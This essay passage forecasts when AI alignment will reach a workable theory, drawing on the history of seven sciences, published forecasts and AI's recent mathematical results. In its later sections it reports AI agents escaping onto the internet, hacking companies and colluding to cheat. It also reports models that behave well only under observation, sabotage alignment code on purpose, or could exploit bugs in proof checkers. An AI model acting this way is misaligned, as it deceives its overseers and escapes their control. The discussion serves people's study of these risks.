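Researchers would also have to check one another's claims. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is small, and he coded it alone, but he calculates that the true share of papers citing such a check is unlikely to be above 28 per cent. German chemists, by contrast, accepted Lavoisier's theory after Hermbstädt repeated the mercury experiment in front of witnesses.

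The hardest part to agree on is the domain the theory must cover. A theory that predicted how today's chatbots behave would be workable for them but might be useless for a superintelligence. A company that sells chatbots might consider alignment settled once it had such a theory, but Yudkowsky and Soares would not.

It is also doubtful whether alignment is one field. Jha and colleagues, discussed at the start, found three competing ideals under the name. The frameworks also answer different questions, so a developer can train a model from feedback, have another AI check the model's work and study the model's neurons at the same time, whereas a chemist could not consistently hold that metals both contain phlogiston and are elements. Researchers do seem to be forming one community, since the Alignment Journal's editors include a philosopher, a mathematician and a neuroscientist. But they share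 a subject more than a theory, and different parts of that subject may reach a workable theory at different times.

### The count for alignment

| Framework | Standing in late 2026 | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised agents | Outgrown, though a minority still works on it | 1 |
| Learning values from behaviour | Outgrown, with its main idea absorbed into feedback training | 1 |
| Feedback and written principles | In general use | 0 |
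| Overseeing stronger systems | In use and under development | 0 |
| Explaining internal mechanisms | In use, but researchers dispute its basic units | 0 |

By the strict count, AI alignment has gone through two frameworks so far. Learning from behaviour is included for the same reason as the ancestral law of heredity, but treating it as an early version of feedback training would lower the count to one. If a framework has to guide the whole field rather than one of its schools, the count is zero, as it was for superconductivity. Including the first wave of interpretability would raise the strict count from two to three, and it would reach four if researchers also abandon superposition.

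The loose count is seven: the two outgrown frameworks; Yudkowsky's 2001 design; coherent extrapolated volition; the game between a robot and a person; the first wave of interpretability; and *iterated amplification*, a 2018 proposal by Christiano and others to train an AI to imitate a person working with many AI assistants. Six other proposals are still in active use or development: human feedback, written principles, debate, training on a weaker model's answers, superposition, and splitting up weights. Including them would bring the total to 13, but any of them could turn out to be part of the workable theory.

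The wait so far is 25 years. It would be 66 years if counted from Wiener's warning, or about ten if counted from when the phrase "AI alignment" came into use.

| Case | Founding date | Settling date | Wait so far | Strict count so far | Loose count so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | 2001 | None yet | 25 years | 2 (range 0–4) | 7 (up to 13) |

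## Forecasts of alignment's timetable and what the cases imply

Few people have forecast when alignment will be solved, and their dates run from 2027 to the 2050s or later. Most of these forecasts rest on a comparison with one other field or on personal judgement. If the seven sciences in the table are a fair sample, alignment has roughly a one-in-seven chance of reaching a workable theory in the next ten years and will most likely take decades, but there are good reasons to doubt that they are.

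### Forecasts from 2022 to 2024

At the London meeting in 2022, the few people who gave a date expected a solution to alignment by 2037. For illustration, the organisers treated 2037 as the middle of a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, and compared it with a public forecast of when artificial general intelligence would arrive. They calculated a 59 per cent chance that the solution would come first. Their curve gave a 16 per cent chance of a solution by the end of 2026. Since there isn't one, the curve now gives about a 41 per cent chance of a solution in the following ten years, far more than the past cases suggest.

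A commenter in another online discussion argued that demanding new fields usually need at least 30 to 40 years to mature. In the commenter's account, the founders' ideas attract talented young people who spend their early careers adding details, and serious criticism comes only from the next generation, 20 or 30 years later. The commenter thought alignment was 10 to 15 years old and had at least another 25 to 35 to go, although the commenter's own figures imply 15 to 30. Only cryptography, at 35 years, fits the 30-to-40-year range, and five of the other six sciences took longer. Founders can also change their minds quickly, as Burnet did when he gave up his enzyme theory of antibodies within eight years and replaced it himself.

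In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea to the systems of that time. He argued that making a superhuman system safe, meaning only that it would not kill literally everyone, "could very reasonably take at least half that long". That would be 2053 or later. He gave no reason for choosing half, and a comparison with one field can't show whether a tenth or double would be a better guess.

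OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) set the shortest published timetable, with a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence in four years. A new team would build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, test it, and then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. One test would be to deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the team's methods detected them. OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. It would consider the problem solved only if the evidence convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety.

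OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never got close to the promised share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. This is little evidence of whether four years would have been enough with the promised resources, but it shows that a research timetable depends on continued funding.

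Forecasters don't expect OpenAI to meet the deadline. On *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 218 people gave a 1 per cent chance of an announcement by 30 June 2027. An older Metaculus question, *Will the control problem be solved*, asked whether a solution would come before a weak form of artificial general intelligence, and its 212 forecasters also settled on 1 per cent. That forecast could be low because they expected AI to advance quickly, rather than because they thought alignment would take very long.

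### Forecasts from 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that alignment will probably take more than a year. He thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research, but he finds a few years plausible with a billion AI researchers that were already aligned and thought a hundred times faster than people. He expects delays partly because developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and retrain a system with a different design.

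Kokotajlo's group has published a plan in which the United States and China hold back superintelligence until 2040, or longer if alignment is still unsolved. Co-author Thomas Larsen described a process lasting "maybe a decade or so" in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Kokotajlo puts the chance of anything like this plan happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and overall he doesn't expect alignment to be solved in time.

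*How hard a problem is alignment*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that about 10 per cent of the work is done, or perhaps 20 per cent if the routine work that AI could take over is excluded. The field has been growing by about 20 per cent a year, so in five years researchers will have done about two and a half times as much work in total, which would bring them to 25 or 50 per cent. If the same growth continued, they would finish in roughly 9 to 13 years, between about 2035 and 2039. The post does not project a finish date, and it warns that the last part of a job usually takes much longer than planned.

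The post describes its starting figure as a gut feeling. The past cases suggest that even experts struggle to get such figures right, because nobody can tell what share of the work is done while a central idea is missing. A theory of heredity would have looked far off in 1880, even though Mendel's paper was already in print, and a theory of combustion might have looked nearly finished in 1750.

Other researchers have given conditions instead of dates. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the central problem is generalisation, or how a model behaves in situations unlike those in its training. He writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that there is no satisfactory theory of it and that researchers seem unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback, thinks no single available approach has better than even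 odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find the answer (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Some people think researchers need less theory than this. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment isn't waiting for "one clever idea" but needs many more rounds of experiments. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. If he is right, people may get safe AI long before a workable theory, as steamboat passengers got safer boilers. The calculations below apply only to the theory.

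### A forecast from the seven sciences

Counted from 2001, alignment is 25 years old. Computability had already settled by that age. The other six fields needed between 10 and 67 more years:

| Field | Total wait | Further wait after 25 years | Further wait after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion | 92 | 67 | 82 |
| Heat | 90 | 65 | 80 |
| Antibody formation | 60 | 35 | 50 |
| Heredity | 47 | 22 | 37 |
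| Superconductivity | 46 | 21 | 36 |
| Cryptography | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| Median | | 28.5 | 43.5 |

Among the six fields that still had no workable theory after 25 years, the median further wait was 28.5 years, halfway between heredity's 22 and antibody formation's 35. The same wait would give alignment a workable theory in about 2055. Only cryptography got one within ten years of the 25-year mark.

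If alignment started in 2016, it is ten years old and the right-hand column applies. The median further wait is 43.5 years, which would mean alignment settles around 2070. None of the six fields settled in the ten years after reaching that age.

This method can't make full use of fields that are still unsettled, because nobody knows their final waits. A *constant-rate model* can. It assumes that a field has the same chance of settling every year, however old it is:

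1. The seven fields waited 378 years in total and settled seven times, or once per 54 years of waiting.
2. The chance that a field is still unsettled after ten more years is *e*^(−10/54), or about 83 per cent.
3. The chance that it settles in those ten years is therefore about 17 per cent.

Cuprate superconductors have been unsettled for 40 years and consciousness for 36. Including them adds 76 years of waiting but no settled field, so the average rises to 454 ÷ 7, or about 65 years, and the ten-year chance falls to 1 − *e*^(−10/65), or about 14 per cent. Adding the 99-year dispute over the interpretation of quantum mechanics would lower it to 12 per cent, although physicists already have a workable theory there. The model's median further wait is about 37 years with the seven settled fields alone and 45 when the two unsettled ones are included.

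The model's results are the same for a 2016 start because they don't depend on a field's age, though they probably should. At a rate of one in 54 years, about 43 per cent of fields, or three of the seven, would settle in their first 30 years, but only computability did. Young fields seem to settle less often than the model predicts, so its 14 per cent is more believable for a field that is 25 years old than for one that is ten.

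A simpler rule uses no past cases. If there is nothing special about the present moment, it is equally likely to fall in the first or second half of the whole wait, so there is an even chance that the remaining wait will be shorter than the wait so far. The physicist J. Richard Gott made this kind of reasoning well known in 1993. He had seen the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that it had an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years; it fell 20 years later.

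For alignment, Gott's rule gives a median further wait of 25 years if we count from 2001 and ten years if we count from 2016. After *t* years, the chance that the wait ends within the next ten is 10/(*t* + 10), which is 29 per cent for the 2001 start and 50 per cent for the 2016 start. Counting from Wiener's warning in 1960 gives a median of 66 years and a ten-year chance of 13 per cent.

| Method | Median further wait, 2001 start | Chance within ten years, 2001 start | Median further wait, 2016 start | Chance within ten years, 2016 start |
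|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past fields at the same age | 28.5 years | 1 in 6 | 43.5 years | 0 in 6 |
| Constant rate, seven settled fields | 37 years | 17% | 37 years | 17% |
| Constant rate, with two unsettled fields | 45 years | 14% | 45 years | 14% |
| Remaining wait equals time elapsed | 25 years | 29% | 10 years | 50% |

The past fields allow a rough test of Gott's rule. Six of them were still unsettled after 25 years. The rule predicts that half of these would settle by year 50, and three did. But when the rule is applied to the same six fields at year ten, it predicts that half would settle by year 20, and none did. The 50 per cent in the last column therefore deserves little weight.

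The number of discarded frameworks was a poor guide to the waits in the table, and it can't be used to predict when alignment's next framework will arrive. It does make alignment look closer to a workable theory. Alignment's provisional strict count is two, and none of the seven sciences discarded more than two frameworks. If alignment followed heat, heredity or antibody formation, its next general framework would be the workable theory. But its count could be anything from zero to four.

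All these estimates are long compared with forecasts of superintelligence. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, a 2026 interview, Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though he says it could take 10 to 20. Under the constant-rate model, the chance of a workable theory within three years is only about 5 per cent. If governments delayed superintelligence until 2040, the chance of having a theory by then would rise to about 19 per cent. Both figures depend on the assumption that research moves no faster now than it did in the past.

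### Whether alignment belongs with these fields

Even if the seven fields were a random sample, seven would be too few for a precise estimate. Under the constant-rate model, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the true average wait is 32 to 115 years, which implies a chance of between 8 and 27 per cent of a workable theory within ten years.

Disputed dates matter about as much. The later founding dates for combustion and heat raise the ten-year chance from 17 to 19 per cent, and the earlier dates lower it to 10. If each theory has to cover the wider domain, the chance is 8 per cent.

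The table also leaves out fields that never find a lasting theory. If 50 of 100 fields never settle on one, and each of the other 50 has a 1-in-54 chance of doing so each year, then about 81 would still be unsettled after 25 years, including the 50 that never settle. About five of those 81, or roughly 6 per cent, would settle in the next ten years. Nobody knows the real share of fields that never settle, so the correction could be much smaller or larger.

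The forecast depends most on the kind of field used for comparison. The five natural sciences alone give a ten-year chance of 14 per cent, while computability and cryptography alone give 37 per cent. Alignment resembles both groups in part. Researchers run experiments on trained networks that nobody fully understands, as chemists did with gases. But they also need definitions, for example of what it means for a system to pursue what its user intends, and a good definition can settle some questions quickly. *How hard a problem is alignment* predicts that the work will resemble nuclear or aviation safety more than cryptography, with many layers of precautions and no single discovery that completes it. None of the seven fields is like that.

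Alignment also differs from all five natural sciences in that its subject keeps changing. Mercury calx gave off the same gas in 1790 as in 1770, but the language models of 2026 are very different from the programs Yudkowsky had in mind in 2001. A theory that is correct for one design could be useless for the next, which could make the wait longer than the table suggests. On the other hand, AI developers can change what they study, as chemists studying fire could not, and they might choose designs that are easier to understand.

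With so many differences, the table can't support a precise forecast, but it is better evidence against confident predictions of a short timetable. Anyone who expects ordinary research to produce a workable theory within five years should be able to explain why alignment will be faster than six of the seven sciences. The table gives less support to the view that a theory is impossible, since it omits the fields that failed.

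### Learning from failure

Yudkowsky and Soares think the number of years matters less than whether researchers can survive their mistakes. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, they write that people would probably solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But without the chance to watch an AI become radically smarter a few times, they expect that even three hundred years would very likely end in agreement on a wrong theory. Scientists usually correct such errors when evidence forces them to, but here the evidence would be a hostile superintelligence, and nobody would survive to correct the theory.

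Their example is astronomy. Most astronomers placed the earth at the centre of the universe for well over a thousand years, until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter through his telescope. This oversimplifies the history a little, because the moons showed only that not everything circles the earth. An astronomer could still hold, as Tycho Brahe had, that the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth. The example still supports their main point, since centuries of careful thought did not make up for missing evidence.

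The history of combustion also supports this. OpenAI's standard for a solution is that it convinces other specialists, and phlogiston would have met that standard in 1750. Chemists found the mistake because they could weigh a calx, or collect the gas it gave off, with little risk. Physicists could also test theories of superconductivity safely, and Einstein's theory of molecular chains failed its test without causing harm. The waits in the table all include many harmless failures like these, so a field that can't rely on them may take longer.

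Those who disagree say alignment researchers can also learn from low-stakes failures, because they can study systems too weak to be catastrophic. According to Transformer, Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment has turned out easier than people feared, since researchers can survive many mistakes and learn from them. He doesn't think a new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone, because models are expensive to train and have improved smoothly. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's disbanded team and now works at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that developers can update their safeguards with each model.

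Some results support Leike's view. In one set of tests, an AI puts a model in situations that might lead it to misbehave, such as an impending shutdown, and another AI judges what the model does. Anthropic's models improved a lot on these tests during 2025. Researchers also deliberately train misaligned models, called *model organisms* after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. *How hard a problem is alignment* points out that lying and blackmail take less than human intelligence, so researchers can study both before AI becomes good enough to succeed at them.

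Developers have had unplanned failures too. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) for the book's first anniversary, describes how AI agents escaped from OpenAI onto the internet in the spring of 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. These failures killed no one and researchers learned from them, which is good evidence that serious failures can come before fatal ones. But Leike had published his optimistic essay in January, so improving test results did not rule out trouble six months later.

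Lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. Leike himself writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Irving expects a sharp change when models become better than the people checking them, and all the existing evidence comes from before that point. He recalls that his team at DeepMind trained a model to answer factual questions without being racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but would write racist poems. The team could see and fix the problem, which they might not be able to do with a superintelligence.

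Models may also learn to behave well only while someone is watching. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models are becoming so good at recognising tests that future experiments will reveal almost nothing about how they would act without human control. Their test scores would keep improving whether or not they were aligned. The researcher suspects that current models may be the most capable whose good behaviour counts as evidence of alignment.

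Leike reports one contrary result. Anthropic found that some of the training data for Claude Opus 4.5 was making the model suspect it was being tested. Without that data, the model was less suspicious and misbehaved less. If it had only been pretending to behave well, it should have misbehaved more. This is encouraging, but it concerns one model from 2025. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI was gradually becoming less able to rely on reading its models' reasoning.

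Researchers can therefore learn a lot from weaker systems, but it is uncertain for how much longer. If they can no longer gather this evidence once AI becomes more capable than its testers, the time before that point is more valuable than the time after. A delay would help most if it kept AI below that level while the research continued.

Cryptographers have long had a version of this problem. A successful eavesdropper has no reason to reveal a break, so they came to rely on exact definitions and proofs. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, is attempting something similar for alignment, with mathematical models and small experiments that imitate a weak supervisor overseeing a stronger system. He doesn't expect a complete proof of safety. A more realistic result would show that one family of training methods can work and another is bound to fail, so developers could drop the second without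 trying it on a superintelligence.

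## Whether more researchers and AI shorten the wait

The table of waits is in years, but a thousand researchers get more done in a year than ten do. Far more people work on alignment now than in 2001, and AI systems have begun to do research. If a field's wait depends on how much work goes into it, a forecast should count researcher-years rather than calendar years.

The seven sciences give this idea only weak support. If the number of scientific papers has doubled every 20 years, the slower of Ludwig Fahrbach's rates, scientists did about 280 times as much work during superconductivity's 46-year wait as during combustion's 92-year wait. If each field had the same share of that work, either superconductivity needed about 280 times as much work as combustion, or something other than a lack of work delayed it. The need for quantum mechanics was certainly part of the reason for the delay.

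Alignment also looks younger when measured by effort. The field has grown by about 20 per cent a year, so about 60 per cent of all alignment work dates from the last five years.

### Olah's scale in researcher-years

Chris Olah's graph of opinions about alignment, mentioned in the section on boilers, has five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. The forum post from early 2026 that guessed alignment was 10 per cent done also tried to put numbers on this scale:

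| Problem | Period | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry, through the Apollo programme | from the first rocket equation to the last moon landing | about 3.5 million |
| P versus NP | 1971 to now, still open | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI alignment | 2001 to now, still open | 3,600–27,000 |

The post's author concluded that alignment is probably more work than steam-engine safety and less than Apollo. By about 1954, rocket engineers had put in 27,000 researcher-years, their best missiles flew 200 miles, and a moon landing seemed decades away. The author feels that alignment is further along now than rocketry was then.

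The author got these rough estimates from AI models. ChatGPT's estimates for alignment went as high as 26,000 researcher-years, whereas Claude's stayed below 13,000, and the author could not find a clear reason for the difference. The steam-engine total of 15,000 to 30,000 years of work includes 500 to 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years, which comes to between 22,500 and 67,500 years. That does not fit into the total unless many of them worked part-time. Inspecting boilers is also not research, so the figure is weak evidence of how long it takes to find a theory.

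An error in the alignment figure would affect the comparison with steam engines most. At the low end of the estimate, alignment has had about as much work as steam-engine safety had by 1870, when most of the job remained. At the high end, it has had as much as steam-engine safety had by the late 1890s, when the job was nearly finished. Few alignment researchers would say their own field is that far along.

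A forecast of the finish date is less sensitive to the estimate of work done so far, because the field is growing so fast. Suppose alignment needs as much work as Apollo did, and the number of researchers grows by 20 per cent a year. They would finish in about 38 years if they have done 3,600 researcher-years of work so far, and in about 27 years if they have done 27,000. A sevenfold error in the starting figure therefore changes the date by only 11 years. But sustaining that growth for even 27 years would require a workforce at least 130 times today's.

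The figure for P versus NP shows the limits of counting labour. Mathematicians have put less work into it than engineers put into making boilers safe, and it is still unsolved because nobody has found the right idea. The post's author accepts that more money and people would not help much with such a problem, but doubts that alignment is one. A reader pointed out that researchers now share results faster and have better tools, so a researcher-year in the 2020s should achieve more than one in the 1800s. This makes the comparison with steam engines even less reliable.

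### Whether older scientists hold fields back

Adding researchers may not help if the people already in charge keep new ideas out. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because "its opponents eventually die". If he was right, part of every wait depends on how long those opponents live, and extra effort would not shorten that part.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the small fields of 452 leading American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and compared them with similar fields whose leaders had survived. After a death, the leader's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the field, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. The newcomers mostly came from other fields and drew on different literature, and their papers were unusually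 likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the leaders, not because the leaders had used their control of grants or journals to keep them out.

However, all this happened within an established framework. Azoulay and colleagues say that tests have found little support for Planck's claim about major changes of theory. The first French chemists to adopt Lavoisier's theory, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men close to him, and younger chemists became quicker to convert only after 1785. Age made little difference to whether British scientists accepted evolution, and older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones.

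Status may matter more than age. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers before and after 2012, when AlexNet led much of the field to adopt neural networks. Researchers who had been successful before then were slower to make the change. Those who kept to their old topics continued to publish plenty of papers, but other researchers cited them less. The old expertise had lost much of its value, so newcomers got their opportunity without anyone having to die. This is encouraging for alignment, because many alignment researchers work in machine learning and publish at the same conferences.

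Two papers from 2026 also suggest that scientists' age alone is not the problem. *The Longevity of Innovation* finds that scientists who keep moving between fields stay innovative throughout their careers, while specialists become less so. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* disputes a claim that American scientists began citing older work because universities ended mandatory retirement in 1994. It points out that the Americans' references were on average only three months older than those of British scientists, and that references have been getting older everywhere for a century.

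In the seven sciences, the gap between settling and acceptance was 3 to 14 years, which supports the sceptics because it is too short for a generation to die out. Most of the delay came earlier, before anyone had stated the theory. Reluctance to challenge a leader could have contributed to that earlier delay, perhaps among Ehrlich's critics or Morgan's students, but nobody has measured the effect.

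### A base rate that AI has disturbed

Mathematics provides a larger sample than the seven sciences, and shows how a base rate can change when AI contributes. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by Bergal for the research group AI Impacts, uses a list of conjectures (statements that mathematicians suspect are true but have not proved) mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when mathematicians posed and settled them. The method also accounts for conjectures that are still unsolved. The results fit a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of the conjectures open at any time are still open 117 years later. The chance of settling a given conjecture is then about 0.6 per cent a year, or 6 per cent in ten years.

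Bergal warns that the list is biased. People may remember old conjectures better if someone solved them, and a conjecture may be famous because it was unusually hard. The study suggests that the conjectures' half-life could be a starting point for forecasting theoretical problems in AI, if those resemble problems in mathematics. That would make the wait for alignment more than twice as long as the seven sciences imply.

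Then AI settled several famous problems within seven months:

| Problem | Posed | Settled in 2026 | Age | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May | 80 years | OpenAI |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | July | 87 years | Anthropic |
| Navier–Stokes problem | 1934, with a formal statement in 2000 | September | 92 years, or 26 | OpenAI |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November | 167 years | Anthropic |

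The first two turned out to be false. The unit distance conjecture proposes a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that an OpenAI model found an arrangement that exceeds this limit. The Jacobian conjecture says that a certain kind of map can always be reversed. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the counterexample sends three different starting points to the same destination, so the starting point can't be worked out from the destination.

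Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that expert forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof.

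Under Bergal's model, 37 per cent of conjectures last longer than 167 years, so one old conjecture being settled is no surprise. The number settled at once is much harder to explain. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026 and hundreds more results in October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave its model, and say that 63 per cent of the 372, or about 234, were fully solved. (Williams gives a total of 706 results.) At a half-life of 117 years, mathematicians would have needed about ten years to settle that many of 4,000 conjectures. The comparison is loose, because most of the 4,000 are less famous than the conjectures on Wikipedia.

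Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each solution cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. Counting human researcher-years would leave out nearly all of this work.

The 117-year half-life was based on what mathematicians achieved without AI, and it was a poor guide to 2026. The seven sciences also found their theories without AI, so how long they waited could be just as poor a guide to alignment, if AI is as good at finding a theory as it is at proving a conjecture.

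### Proving a conjecture and finding a concept

A mathematical conjecture is stated exactly, and everyone agrees on what would settle it, but a field without a workable theory often lacks the concepts to state its problem. In 1868, nobody could have asked a machine to prove that genes lie on chromosomes, because nobody had the concept of a gene.

In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta argues that current AI is good at prediction within a framework but not at replacing the framework. He suggests that an AI trained on breeders' records could predict the size and colour of offspring very well without ever discovering the gene. Galton's ancestral law was a real case of prediction without the gene. Djajadikerta also describes a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems, which predicted the planets' orbits accurately but had not learned the law of gravity.

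In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) proposes testing whether an AI given everything scientists knew in 1905 would discover special relativity. He doubts it would, because Einstein had to abandon the usual ideas of space and time, while language models recombine what they have read. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, and that the ones they come up with are boring, obviously true or obviously false.

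But new links between old ideas can lead to progress, and AI has already found one. In March 2026, Tao told an interviewer that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. OpenAI's model made such a link when it applied algebraic number theory to the unit distance problem. Within weeks, four mathematicians used related methods to disprove a version of another Paul Erdős conjecture. Recombining old ideas can also produce a new theory. Burnet's clonal selection combined Ehrlich's receptors with Jerne's selection, and Fisher reconciled Mendel with the biometricians.

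Predictions of what AI can't do have also quickly become outdated. Buzzard said in July that AI could not yet write a delicate proof of 150 pages. Four months later, Alpöge released the Riemann proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says it would fill more than 250,000 pages in ordinary writing.

It is too early to know whether that proof contains new concepts, because nobody understands it yet. It was also joint work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started from a simpler setting and guided the search to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Most of OpenAI's October results, by contrast, came from a single prompt.

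I think AI will probably shorten some parts of a wait much more than others. Physicists had the right ingredients for a theory of superconductivity by 1950 and took seven more years to derive the result. An AI good at mathematics might have done this in days. It is much less clear that AI would have helped during the previous 39 years, when physicists did not know what to derive. Alignment has some problems that mainly need a derivation, such as whether any scheme for an off button can meet a given list of requirements. But researchers still disagree about what a feature of a network is and what an aligned system would be.

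### Checking the work of AI researchers

AI systems already do some alignment research, such as testing other models for misbehaviour and describing what neurons respond to. According to the author's replies to readers of the post on Olah's scale, AI helps alignment researchers mainly with coding and mathematics, and this help is growing fast. The author adds that, in experiments, misaligned models have sabotaged alignment code or deliberately written it badly. Anyone who relies on AI to do alignment research therefore needs a way to check its work.

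Mathematicians have an excellent way. Alpöge wrote the Riemann proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and it came to 17 million lines. Volunteers checked it within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had to establish:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
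3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid according to several independent checking programs.

Even this system needed strengthening, because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in the checking programs (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Some people worried that an AI asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI do this without being told to, but he wrote a checker that is itself proved correct, and the volunteers used it to check the Riemann proof.

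Computers can do almost all of the last three checks. Human experts had to do the first, and they could do it because mathematicians have agreed on the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. Researchers have not agreed on what alignment means. An AI could prove that a system meets some formal definition of safety, but the system could still be dangerous if the definition left something out. Cryptographers had the same problem until Goldwasser and Micali defined security for public-key encryption.

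Without a formal proof, mistakes are easier to miss, even in mathematics. On Christmas Day 2025, two young enthusiasts announced that an AI had solved one of Erdős's open problems. A few hours later, someone noticed that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. OpenAI had withdrawn three of its October proofs and repaired 14 others within days. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read.

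AI can help with the checking too. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician's 940-page draft proof, written without AI, also became public. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. But Jeannot warns that checks work only if the checker is independent. If AI systems built on the same model propose a hypothesis, run the experiment and review the result, they may share a blind spot and miss a mistake. Developers may then train the next model on that mistake. This is a serious worry for alignment, where the mistake could be a belief that the models are safe.

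### What a tenfold speed-up would do

The assumed speed of research affects these forecasts more than any other assumption. If AI made research ten times faster from now on, ten years would produce as much research as a hundred years at the present pace. In the constant-rate model, the chance of a workable theory within ten years would rise from 17 per cent to 1 − *e*^(−100/54), or about 84 per cent.

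But AI might speed up only part of the work. Suppose half of the time goes to calculations, coding and proofs, which AI does ten times faster, and the other half goes to finding concepts and checking results, which take as long as before. Ten years of work would then take 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 years, so research would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI makes ten times faster | Overall speed | Chance within three years | Chance within ten years |
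|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% | 17% |
| Half | 1.8 | 10% | 29% |
| Nine-tenths | 5.3 | 25% | 62% |
| All | 10 | 43% | 84% |

Even if AI did half of the work instantly, the chance of a workable theory within ten years would be only 31 per cent. The forecast therefore depends more on how much of the work still needs people than on how fast AI gets.

If AI makes both alignment research and research on more powerful AI ten times faster, alignment researchers will get no more done before superintelligence arrives than they would have without AI's help. They could even get less done, because improvements in capability are easier to check than improvements in safety. Companies could offset this by giving alignment research a larger share of their computing power, though OpenAI's superalignment team never received the share it was promised.
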